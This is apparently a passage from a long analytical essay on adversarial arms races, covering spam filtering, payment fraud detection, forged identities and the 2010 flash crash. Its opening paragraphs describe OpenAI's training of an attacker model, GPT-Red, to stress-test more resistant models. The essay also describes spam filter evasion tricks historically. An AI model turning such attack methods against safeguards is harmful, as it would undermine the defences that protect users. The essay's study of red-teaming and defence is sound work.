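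OpenAI hopes for a "flywheel" in which more resistant models help train stronger attackers, which then help train even more resistant models. But the attackers may run short of successes to learn from. At a success rate of 0.05%, an attacker succeeds on average once in 2,000 attempts. OpenAI's set-up reduces this risk by often showing the attacker how likely the defender was to choose each word, so the attacker can tell which failures came close. The attacker can also train against older models that it still beats, which keeps some contests winnable, as moderated virulence does in simulated evolution.

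OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys to keep its skills from people who would misuse them. But outside the laboratory, those people can use other models, set their own budgets and choose their own targets, and they have no reason to stop when the defender needs time to catch up.

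## Spam and spam filters

Spammers and filter makers have been adapting to each other since the 1990s, using their own money and without a researcher in charge. Collectors saved millions of spam messages, and old releases of at least one filter still run, but nobody kept every version of both sides, as a laboratory can. The surviving record shows that some adaptations were very fast, others took years, and a great deal of old spam never went away.

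### Moves and replies

Early filters looked for particular words. eWeek reported that by 2003 spammers were getting past them with misspellings such as "V!agra" and with text that only the filter could see, such as white letters on a white background. Other filters learned from examples how strongly each word suggested spam. These did better at first, but spammers then padded their messages with innocent words.

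Spammers then began putting their text in images. According to Kaspersky, a security company, graphical techniques distinguished the spam of 2006. Some filters used software to read the text in images, and eWeek's *The Spammers Strike Back* describes how spammers responded by adding specks, changing colours and distorting letters, so that people could still read the text but the software often couldn't.

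An older trick returned once filter makers were concentrating on pictures. Hines (2009), in *Vintage Spam Recipes*, reported that Symantec researchers were again seeing text hidden in HTML attachments, a method that image spam had replaced. This looks like cycling, although one security company's sighting doesn't show that the trick worked again. Other tricks may never have gone away. Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, were still studying text that attackers hide with a message's formatting code.

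Another defence is to filter mail by sender instead of by text, using blacklists of the internet addresses of computers that have sent spam. According to slides presented to NANOG, an association of network operators, about 95% of "bots" (infected computers that spammers control) were on at least one blacklist. But only about half of the addresses were listed when spammers used network routes that existed just long enough to send the messages. Spammers also used a widening range of addresses over four years, according to Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009).

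Sender authentication lets a mail provider check that a message comes from the domain it names. The main standards date from the 2000s and early 2010s, but Google and Yahoo did not require all bulk senders to use them until 2024. Authentication makes it harder to forge a bank's domain, but a spammer can still register a new domain and authenticate mail from it.

How quickly spammers responded depended heavily on the defence. The figures below for text rules come from Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. The figures for blacklists come from researchers, including Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues in *Spamcraft*, who infiltrated Storm, a large network of bots, in 2007 and 2008.

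| What the spammers changed | Defence | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Types of message that became common around 2004 | New text rules | About three years |
| Types of message that began to spread in 2007 | New text rules | About two years |
| Active bots that were not yet on a blacklist but later joined it | Blacklist of senders | 1.5 hours (median) |
| Web addresses in a pharmacy campaign | Blacklist of domains | 18 minutes on average |

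Spammers' own speed varied just as much. Storm's pharmacy campaign used 557 domains, each for 5.6 days on average, and generally dropped them soon after they were blacklisted. By contrast, jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) describes a text rule that still matched a good portion of spam in May 2005, a year after its developers published it and eight months after they released it to users. The rule belonged to SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up points from hundreds of such rules. In a large collection of mail, it matched 17% of the spam and no honest mail.

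The post suggests two reasons. Many spammers probably used pirated software and couldn't get updates, and SpamAssassin's users may have mattered less to them than the customers of a big provider such as AOL. A blacklisted domain is useless almost everywhere and cheap to replace, whereas mail with a header that one filter flags may still reach most recipients.

### A filter that expects to be fooled

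A spam filter that is retrained after each new trick lags behind spammers. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) built a filter that computes the spammer's best response in advance.

The experiments started with an ordinary learning filter. It scores each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in honest mail, and blocks a message if the total score is above a threshold. The spammer knows the scores and can lower the total by adding words that are more common in honest mail. Each added word reduced the spammer's payoff by 1, and getting a message through increased it by 20.

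Suppose a message scores 12 points over the filter's threshold and each innocent word added to it takes off 1.5 points (these scores are invented). The spammer needs eight words, which cost 8 in total, and the message earns 20, for a net gain of 12. A more blatant message, 36 points over, would need 24 words. These would cost 24, more than the message would earn, so the spammer sends it unchanged and the filter blocks it. A filter can therefore stop spam that could have been disguised to get past it, if the disguise would cost too much.

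The anticipating filter estimates how much spam the spammer would have disguised to look like the message it receives, and adds that to the spam that looked like this from the start. For example, a large batch of mail might contain 25 honest messages and one undisguised spam message of a type that scores just under the threshold, so an ordinary filter lets them all through. But if the easiest disguise would turn another 200 spam messages into this type, the odds are 201 to 25, or about 8 to 1, that such a message is spam.

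Whether the odds that a message is spam are high enough to block it depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. In one version, the filter earned 1 point for a correct decision, lost 1 for missing spam and lost 10 for blocking honest mail. Blocking then gave the higher expected score when the odds of spam were above 5.5 to 1. The message's odds were above that threshold, so the filter blocked it.

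Dalvi and colleagues tested this version on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 honest ones.

| Filter | Spammer's disguise | Spam missed | Honest mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The recovery against added words was almost complete because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs, gains and method, and the spammer assumed the filter was still the ordinary one. Neither condition would hold for long outside an experiment.

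When the researchers let both sides keep responding, the filter's results alternated between two values. The spammer padded messages with the most innocent words. The next filter learned that those words now appeared in spam, so the spammer switched to others. Once the first words no longer appeared in spam, they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The cycle was possible because each round's word model used only that round's mail.

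Keeping older mail should help, and Bhuthegowda (2018) tested this in a similar contest in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*. When the simulated spammer added words to disguise its mail, filters trained on mail from every round did much better than filters trained only on the latest round. But a filter that accumulated only undisguised mail did about as well as the other accumulating filters, so the advantage probably came from having more examples rather than from training on earlier disguises. When the spammer removed suspicious words instead, filters that had accumulated disguised mail did best.

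### Old filters on new spam

In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked how often spam matched each of 495 SpamAssassin tests from month to month. They sorted the techniques that the tests detect into those that died out, those that persisted despite detection ("co-existence"), and those with a more complicated history. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007.

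| Course of the technique | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complicated | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

The two studies' agreement that about half of the spam techniques died out is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which also count a technique as extinct if it hardly ever appeared. A slight change to a technique can also be recorded as an extinction. If spammers replace "V1agra" with "V!agra", a test for the first spelling stops matching, although the trick is the same.

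Calais Guerra and colleagues came closer to the method used in simulated evolution, where researchers test competitors against past and future opponents. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and early 2010. They switched off blacklists and used only rules about the messages themselves.

New rules in a SpamAssassin release generally matched the most spam around the time of the release, and fewer of them matched later spam. Spam with invalid dates fell from 23% of messages to 4% after SpamAssassin began to detect it, and subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Other techniques became more common after detection. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%, and one sign that the sending computer had a temporary address, which spammers who rely on infected home computers can't easily remove,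 rose from 1% to 7%.

The filter may not have caused these declines, because developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak is likely to decline anyway. The researchers attribute the decline of one family of HTML disguises to detection by filters, and note that SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in a 2004 release. But they date the start of the decline to the end of 2003, so that release can't have started it, though other filters might have.

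The results for the 2007 release show a hint of cycling. It was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Its share rose again in 2010, perhaps because spammers had noticed that the newest release was worse at detecting an old tactic. SpamAssassin's developers had removed 253 of 636 rules between those two releases, so a return to an old tactic is plausible. However, the data for 2010 cover only January and February.

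The evidence for coexistence is stronger. In those two months, the newest release was the best match for about 60% of spam, and older releases were better for the rest. Almost half of all spam still belonged to one group of messages that the 2007 and 2009 releases both caught about 99% of the time. Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that filters face many opponents at different stages of development, some of them using old software. The Storm researchers found that many small mail domains seemed to have no effective defence, which gives spammers another reason to keep sending outdated spam.

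Filters did make some progress against older spam. The 2009 release performed best on spam from its own year and several earlier years, though not 2006. But Calais Guerra and colleagues tested the filters only on spam, so a filter that blocked all mail would have scored perfectly. Their results therefore can't show whether newer releases were better at telling spam from legitimate mail.

Scientific American's *Spam* points out that a useful collection needs private messages to compare with the spam, and such honest mail is hard to get. Bhuthegowda had to use mail from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, as the honest mail for every year from 2000 to 2016. A filter trained on spam from 2000 soon failed on later spam, while filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 or 2015 did well across nearly the whole period. Spam may have stopped changing much, or the filters may have learned to recognise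 Enron's mail, since the names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of honest mail.

The spam archives are selective too. The largest comes from trap addresses that no real person uses, so it misses messages written for a particular victim. A single large sender can also dominate it. If that sender goes out of business, a technique may seem to die out even though no one has adapted. Part of Irwin and Friedman's collection has the opposite bias, because it contains only spam that had got past a blacklist.

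### Twelve million messages per customer

The Storm researchers also measured what spam earned. They changed the links in some of the network's messages to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy website, and counted the people who tried to buy something.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 348 million |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 83 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
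| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one customer for every 12 million messages. The 28 orders came to $2,732 over 26 days. The researchers estimated that they had diverted about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put revenue from the whole pharmacy campaign at about $7,000 a day. They warned against applying the figures to other campaigns.

Spam-for-hire services charged about $80 per million messages at the time, roughly ten times the revenue from a million of these messages. If the pharmacy kept half the revenue, sending had to cost less than about $4 per million for the spammer to profit. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's owners were sending the spam for themselves.

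At margins like these, a filter can hurt a spammer without stopping every message. If one message in 100 gets through instead of one in 50, the spammer has to send twice as many to make the same sales. Kreibich and colleagues think spam grew partly because better filtering drove spammers to recruit more bots to maintain their profits.

Storm sent spam in large volumes but varied the text little. The pharmacy campaign used only ten versions of the message body in 241 days of observation, and varied them by inserting words from lists. Nearly half of Storm's campaigns used a single template. Nine tiny campaigns looked like the operators' tests of whether messages would pass filters. Kreibich and colleagues conclude that spammers could operate on this scale without "truly sophisticated mechanisms". The spammers' effort escalated, as in Richardson's equations, but there was little sign that their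 ability grew.

### Cutting off servers and banks

Storm stopped sending spam in September 2008, when its hosted servers went offline. In November, internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several other large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but it was back near its old level by the following spring. The spammers still had their software, address lists and customers.

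Spam's share of mail understates such a shock. If spam falls by two thirds, from 900 messages to 300, while legitimate mail stays at 100, spam's share drops only from 90% to 75%. Kaspersky reported a modest fall in the share for 2008 and linked it to the loss of sending platforms. It also saw fewer advertisements for real products and more criminal spam, which it attributed to the economic crisis.

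Payment services were harder to replace. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced the whole chain of a spam sale, including the bank that collected the money. Banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis handled payments for 95% of product spam, according to Virus Bulletin's summary of the study, *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). Sellers rarely changed banks because switching was expensive. According to the article, closing these banks probably would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

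In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied what happened when brand owners and card companies tried to cut off the shops' payments. An investigator buys something from a shop, identifies the account that receives the money, and complains to Visa or Mastercard. Evidence from two years and hundreds of test purchases suggested that brand owners could suppress much of the trade this way, and Krebs on Security (2012) judged that this approach might work far better than tougher laws.

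The sellers adapted to this as well. USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a talk on counterfeit goods, describes "rogue payment facilitators" that keep card payments flowing for such shops. The method also depends on test purchases, so a shop that learns to recognise investigators can refuse their orders. Still, finding a new bank takes much more time and money than registering a new domain, so each successful complaint hurts the seller more than another blacklist entry.

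The payment studies provide better evidence about the effect on shops than about how much spam people receive. Botnets also shut down in those years, so it is hard to credit any fall in spam to the banks alone. Cutting off card payments does not stop spam that steals passwords or spreads malicious software, and a spammer who can no longer sell pills may turn to fraud.

### Messages written by language models

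Storm's programs assembled messages from templates, while a language model can rewrite the whole text for each recipient at very little cost. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, this lowers the cost of changing a word. Their anticipating filter handled rewording worse than any other disguise, missing 164 messages with synonyms compared with 93 with added words.

The security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that by April 2025 language models wrote 51% of the spam in its sample, but only 14% of the messages that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain money. Both estimates depend on software that guesses whether a text is machine-written.

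The figures can't show whether such messages get past filters more often, because the sample contained only messages that Barracuda had already detected. If language models wrote 51% of the spam a filter caught and 70% of the spam it missed, that would be good evidence that they help spammers evade the filter. Checking this requires a sample of the missed spam.

Rewriting a message also leaves much of the evidence that a filter can use. The spam still comes from a particular computer and usually asks the reader to visit a site, reply or pay. Language models should therefore be most effective against filters that rely on wording. They may help spammers more by making false messages more convincing to readers than by getting them past filters.

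### What a catch rate leaves out

Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Some filters appear to have reached such rates by 2008, so the figure doesn't necessarily reflect decades of progress. That year, the Storm researchers added test accounts to the pharmacy campaign's address lists. Only about 68 messages in a million reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail, which means each filter caught more than 99.99%. One campaign can't represent all spam, however.

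The catch rate also depends on which messages a provider counts. Hotmail refused most of Storm's messages before they entered its system, while Gmail accepted many and filed them as junk. Suppose two providers each receive 1,000 spam messages and let ten into the inbox. If one refuses 900 and counts only the other 100, its catch rate is 90%. The other accepts and counts all 1,000, so it reports 99%, although customers of both see the same amount of spam.

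A fall in spam volume is also a poor measure of who is winning. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu examined 15 years of spam after reports that declining volume meant the spam business was ending. They concluded that spammers had become more changeable and were not disappearing.

The amount of spam that a filter misses is the hardest number to obtain, because providers learn about much of it only when users complain. Google and Yahoo also use complaints to judge bulk senders, who must keep the share of their messages reported as spam below 0.3%. Google calculates this rate from messages that reached the inbox, so a sender whose mail goes almost entirely to the junk folder can have a very low complaint rate.

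## Payment and identity fraud

A bank is more likely than a mail provider to find out what it missed, because most people complain when money disappears from their account. But the complaint may take weeks to arrive, so the bank's software learns mostly from old fraud, while a fraudster knows almost at once whether a payment has gone through.

### How a bank checks a card payment

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on the one that their industrial partner uses every day. It works like this:

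1. The terminal, or a server at the card's issuer, checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit.
2. Fixed rules block payments that look clearly fraudulent. For example, a rule might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website.
3. The system authorises every payment that remains, then adds information about the cardholder's habits, such as average weekly spending and the place of the last purchase.
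4. Hand-written rules and a trained model each give the payment a score. A card used on two continents within an hour might score 0.95.
5. Investigators phone the holders of the cards with the highest scores. If a payment was fraudulent, they block the card.

In their tests, the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The larger of their two data sets held more than 54 million online payments from ten months, or about 180,000 a day. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent, or roughly 360 a day, though several could come from one card.

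Fraud is so rare that a model could be right 99.8% of the time by approving everything. The researchers therefore used 100 decision trees, trained each one on the known frauds and a similar number of randomly chosen genuine payments, and combined their results.

### Labels that arrive late or never

The bank retrains the model every night. To do so it needs labels, which record whether each past payment was fraudulent or genuine.

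Investigators supply some labels within a day, but only for cards that the current model has ranked as risky. The rest come much later, when a customer disputes a payment or enough time has passed that the bank assumes it was genuine. Fraud that nobody notices therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine.

If the bank pools all these labels, the new ones have little influence because the old ones far outnumber them. Eight days of delayed labels cover about 1.4 million payments, while investigators check only 1,500 cards in 15 days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one model on each kind of label and averaged the two scores. A payment scored 0.9 by one model and 0.5 by the other averages 0.7, so it ranks below a payment that both score at 0.8. Investigators who followed the averaged scores found more fraud than those who followed a model trained on the pooled labels.

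The investigators' labels are a biased sample, so the researchers tried a standard correction that gives less weight to over-represented payments. This made the alerts worse, because the over-represented payments were the ones most likely to be fraudulent.

Payments that the fixed rules block are a harder problem, because they never enter the data. In an invented example, a rule blocks 1,000 payments a week, and 60% of such payments were fraudulent when an investigator wrote it. If fraudsters have since changed tactics and only 1% are fraudulent, the rule now blocks 990 legitimate payments a week. In the bank's records, only complaints would reveal this. To check the rule, the bank could let through a random 20 of the payments it blocks. About 12 would be fraudulent if the rate were still 60%, and usually none would be if it had fallen to 1%.

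*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) treats the choice of which payments to investigate as part of the learning problem. But checking a payment that is informative but probably genuine takes time away from a riskier card, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check such payments.

### What a week's delay does

To measure the effect of delay, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared their delayed model with an ideal one that had correct labels for every payment of the past week. The ideal model trained on seven days of payments and the delayed model on eight, but the ideal model found more fraud because the newest payments were more useful.

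The researchers also created sudden changes by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. Card precision, the share of checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent, fell by 12.5% from the first month to the second when the model was trained only on delayed labels, and by 7.7% when a separate model was trained on investigators' labels.

Honest customers also change their behavior, buying more, and different things, before holidays, so these losses don't measure how fast fraudsters adapt. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) looked for changes directly in Belgian payments from March to May 2015, instead of waiting for a model's errors to rise. This gives an earlier warning, but a change in shopping habits could trigger it as easily as a new type of fraud.

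Card precision can also rise when a model has not improved. Every model in the study did best around February 2015, when there were the most fraudulent cards, and poorly in October 2014, when there were the fewest. If 40 of 100 checked cards are fraudulent, the model has found 80% of the fraudulent cards on a day with 50 of them, but only 10% on a day with 400. The bank learns the day's total only after the late labels arrive.

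The tests assumed a delay of 7 or 15 days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the usual delay for fraud labels as 30 to 180 days, and says standard methods for detecting change from a model's errors can't work unmodified with labels that late. A fraudster who changed methods every month could stay ahead of most confirmed labels, unless investigators or other banks noticed the new method first.

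### Chip cards and remote fraud

A payment card's chip is much harder to counterfeit than its magnetic strip, but it doesn't protect a card number typed into a website. Cordray (2016), in *Why US card fraud is now present and accounted for*, predicted that as chips spread, American card fraud would move to remote payments, as it had in other developed countries.

The figures for the first year fit this prediction. According to the Federal Reserve (2018), chip payments rose from 3.2% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Fraud with counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, while the total number of fraudulent card payments rose from 63.5 million to 71.4 million.

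Growth in online shopping could have produced some of this rise, since more remote payments mean more fraud even if each payment is as safe as before, but it would not by itself raise the rate of fraud. American Banker's *Noncash payments fraud is on the rise* reports from the same research that the rate of remote card fraud also rose significantly, while the in-person rate fell notably.

An existing trend is harder to rule out. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) shows that fraudulent credit card payments had already risen from 14.0 million in 2012 to 30.4 million in 2015, when hardly anyone paid by chip. Remote fraud might have kept growing even without the switch to chip cards.

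Europe has longer records. The table uses the European Central Bank's *Report on card fraud* (2012) and *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*. The amounts for 2010 and 2020 are calculated from percentages in those reports.

| Year | Remote card fraud | Fraud in shops and at cash machines | All card fraud, as a share of value paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €0.63 billion | €0.63 billion | 0.040% |
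| 2020 | €1.46 billion | €0.27 billion | 0.036% |
| 2021 | €1.28 billion | €0.25 billion | 0.028% |

From 2010 to 2020, remote fraud grew by more than twice as much as in-person fraud fell, so criminals did more than move the same thefts online. The growth of online shopping probably gave them more to steal.

That explanation can be tested directly with more recent data. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, published by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, shows that the card fraud rate rose from 0.026% of value in the first half of 2022 to 0.031% in the second half of 2024. Over the same period, remote payments grew from 22% to 28% of card spending. The report's figures imply a remote fraud rate of about 0.10% at the start and 0.09% at the end, with slightly higher values in between. If the remote and in-person rates had both stayed at their 2022 levels, the move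 to online shopping alone would have raised the overall rate to about 0.032%, so the rise is not evidence that fraudsters were getting better.

### Stronger authentication

By the end of 2020, European banks and payment companies had to apply "strong customer authentication" to most electronic payments, which requires payers to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. In 2021, remote card fraud fell by 12% even though the total value of card payments grew by 12%, but the ECB cautions that the pandemic limited travel and the use of cards abroad.

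Payments to merchants outside the euro payments area, where the rule did not apply, offer a rough comparison.

| Cross-border card payments, 2020 to 2021 | Change in value paid | Change in fraud | Change in fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To merchants inside the area | +25.5% | −16% | −33% |
| To merchants outside the area | +21.6% | +6% | −13% |

The fraud rate fell by 13% even where the rule didn't apply. If the same causes reduced fraud inside the area, authentication could account for most of the remaining 20 percentage points. However, the comparison overstates the benefit if fraudsters moved from merchants inside the area to merchants outside it. They had reason to move, given that in 2024 the fraud rate for card payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area was about 17 times the rate for domestic payments.

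Fraudsters may also target exemptions, which let banks and payment companies skip the extra check if they calculate that a remote payment carries little risk. In 2024, card payments exempted for this reason had fraud rates of 0.08% to 0.09%, close to the 0.091% for all remote card payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters aim at payments likely to qualify for common exemptions. But the rates could also be this close because the calculations were poor at identifying safe payments, so they don't establish that fraudsters had learned to exploit the exemptions.

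### Payments that customers make themselves

Authentication confirms who is paying, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from persuading the customer to pay. For example, a caller may pretend to work for the bank and tell the customer to move their savings to a "safe" account. The customer then uses their own phone and enters the correct code. In its review of 2021, the ECB warned that success against card fraud might lead fraudsters to turn to this kind of manipulation.

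Manipulation made up 57% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in the European Economic Area in early 2022 and 76% in late 2024. A growing share could simply mean that other fraud was shrinking, so the amounts are more informative. The report's totals and percentages imply these figures:

| Fraudulent bank transfers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the payer | about €1.3 billion | about €1.9 billion |
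| All other kinds | about €0.7 billion | about €0.65 billion |

All the growth in transfer fraud in 2024 therefore came from manipulation.

It is less certain that authentication caused this growth. Full European figures on manipulation begin only in 2022, after the rule took effect, so there is no earlier baseline to compare them with. Scams have also grown in the United States, where the European rule does not apply. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, and investment scams were the largest category. Scams would probably have increased somewhat in Europe even without the rule.

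Faster payments may have helped too, although the evidence is mixed. In the EU countries with complete data, the number of instant transfers grew by 98% over three years, while the number of fraudulent ones grew by 175%. But the total value of fraudulent instant transfers grew by 59%, compared with 74% for all instant transfers, as the average fraudulent transfer became smaller.

A fraud model has fewer signs of fraud to detect in these cases because the payer is the account holder. The amounts may not stand out either. The average fraudulent transfer in 2024 was €2,155, while the average transfer overall, including those between companies, was €5,370.

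Banks may also have less reason to adapt. Under Dawkins and Krebs's "life-dinner principle", the side with more to lose should adapt faster, but much of the loss from payment fraud falls on customers, who can't retrain the bank's model. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024 and 38% of the losses from card fraud (EBA, 2025).

### Forged faces and voices

Some fraudsters impersonate an existing customer or invent a new one. Banks that open accounts online often ask an applicant to photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face, then use software to look for signs of forgery. Fraudsters can also use a cloned voice to impersonate someone over the phone.

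Forgery detectors usually learn from collections of real and forged recordings, so they have the same labelling problem as card-fraud models. A forged applicant who passes looks like any other customer until someone misuses the account, and the bank may never learn that it turned away an honest applicant.

A high score on a collection of old forgeries shows what Miconi calls historical progress. To estimate performance against future forgeries, a tester needs examples from tools that appeared after the detector's training. In an invented example, a detector catches 95% of forgeries from old tools and 60% from a new one. When a tenth of fraudsters use the new tool, the detector catches 91.5% of all forgeries. Once nine tenths have noticed that the tool works and bought it, the detector catches 63.5%, although neither the detector nor the tool has changed.

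False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. If 20 of 10,000 applications are forged, a detector that catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine applications will flag 19 forgeries and about 100 genuine applications.

The best-known official count of AI in fraud comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report of its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) referred to AI, and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives the figures together.

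The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that referred to AI and $21,000 in all complaints. The difference may reflect the types of scam involved rather than AI making scams more profitable. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losces came from investment scams, which tend to involve large sums. These scams made up 71% of AI-related losses, compared with 41% of losses overall. AI-related complaints accounted for about 2% of losses from all other crimes.

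The FBI says the AI count may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a voice or message was synthetic. Some may blame AI for a scam that didn't use it. The count covers any reference to AI, so it doesn't measure how many forged faces or voices got past a bank's checks.

### Losses in total and per euro paid

The joint European report gives fraud totals and rates for 2024. The totals for cash withdrawals and e-money (prepaid electronic balances) are the number of frauds multiplied by their average value.

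| Type of payment | Value of fraud | Share of value paid |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | €2.5 billion | 0.001% |
| Cards | €1.3 billion | 0.033% |
| Cash withdrawals | about €135 million | 0.010% |
| Direct debits | €112 million | 0.001% |
| E-money | about €100 million | 0.018% |
| All | €4.2 billion | 0.002% |

The fraud rate, measured as the share of value lost, is about 33 times higher for card payments than for transfers between accounts. Total losses are still larger for transfers because their overall value is so large. Much of that value comes from companies, so the transfer rate is a poor guide to the risk a person faces when paying a stranger.

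Total losses rose by 17% from 2023, yet the EBA and ECB describe the overall rate as stable at about 0.002%. A 50% increase in the rate, from 0.0016% to 0.0024%, would not show at that level of rounding.

The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that Irish payment fraud losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025. Vixio puts Britain's card fraud rate in 2020 at 0.060%, well above the 0.036% in the euro payments area, but these figures are too old to describe the current position.

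The FBI's $20.9 billion isn't comparable with the European total. It comes from victims' complaints to the bureau's complaint centre, the IC3, about many kinds of internet crime, and there is no matching value of payments to divide it by. The IC3 lists only $282 million for credit card and cheque fraud in 2025, whereas counterfeit cards alone cost about nine times as much in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve. People who lose money on a card probably complain to their bank rather than the FBI, so the complaint figures are more useful for scams than for card fraud.

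### How much is machine against machine

Part of this contest is between programs. The EBA and ECB think fraudsters may be testing large batches of card numbers to find payments that go through without authentication. A program that tries thousands of cards and concentrates on the shops and amounts that work is an adaptive system, and so is the model the bank retrains each night. The two are only loosely coupled, though, because most of the bank's fraud labels arrive late.

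Chips and authentication account for the clearest changes in the official figures, and neither is a learning system. Criminals' responses to them also look more like business decisions than machine learning. Criminals moved to websites and probably to merchants outside Europe, and they persuaded customers to make payments themselves. They can buy software or stolen card details, and such details were behind 56% of remote card fraud by value in 2024. They can also recruit people to make phone calls or to receive stolen money in their own accounts.

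Companies that sell fraud protection tend to say that fraudsters and defenders are adapting to each other faster. Adams (2026), in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*, reports the payment processor Adyen's claim that payment crime is falling overall but shifting to AI and to consumer behaviour that is hard to spot. European data fit the shift to less visible fraud, but European losses were still rising in 2024, and Adyen has a commercial interest in the claim.

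Official fraud figures, like a spam filter's catch rate, can't establish that escalation has occurred. A bank could test its saved fraud-detection models on payments from other years, but the data would still lack the payments its rules had blocked.

There is little sign of cycling either. Counterfeit card fraud in Europe fell by 37% in 2020 and another 42% in 2021, when it made up only 3% of fraud at cash machines. Unlike SpamAssassin's developers, who deleted many old rules, banks have kept the chip, so a criminal who goes back to copying magnetic stripes has to find a terminal that still accepts them.

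## Trading, pricing and software security

A trading program can measure the effect of an order within milliseconds, whereas a bank may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent. Trading programs have brought a market close to breakdown in minutes. Pricing programs have settled on high prices in simulations, and perhaps at petrol stations too. In software security, programs now find flaws faster than people can repair them.

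### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered within minutes. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that investors use to bet on the S&P 500 share index or to insure against a fall in it. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official report by the staff of two US regulators, which describes these events:

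1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. Prices were already unusually volatile, and there were fewer buyers than normal.
2. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the contracts. Other traders bought contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.
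4. With few other buyers, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings.
5. By 2:45:28, the price had fallen by 5.1%. Buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
6. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.
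7. Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The 9% rule created a feedback loop, because trading among the other programs raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If each contract it sold changed hands n times within a minute, that would add n to the volume, and the program would sell another 0.09n contracts in the next minute. As in Richardson's equations, the loop grows without limit only if the multiplier, 0.09n, is above 1, which requires n to be at least 12. If n is 5, the program sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would if its own contracts didn't count towards the volume.

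### Who or what caused it

The official report did not name the seller. According to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the press widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market.

The timing also casts doubt on whether the sale fully explains the crash. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price stopped falling. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* describes a firm, apparently the same one, that kept selling until 2:51. If so, it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering.

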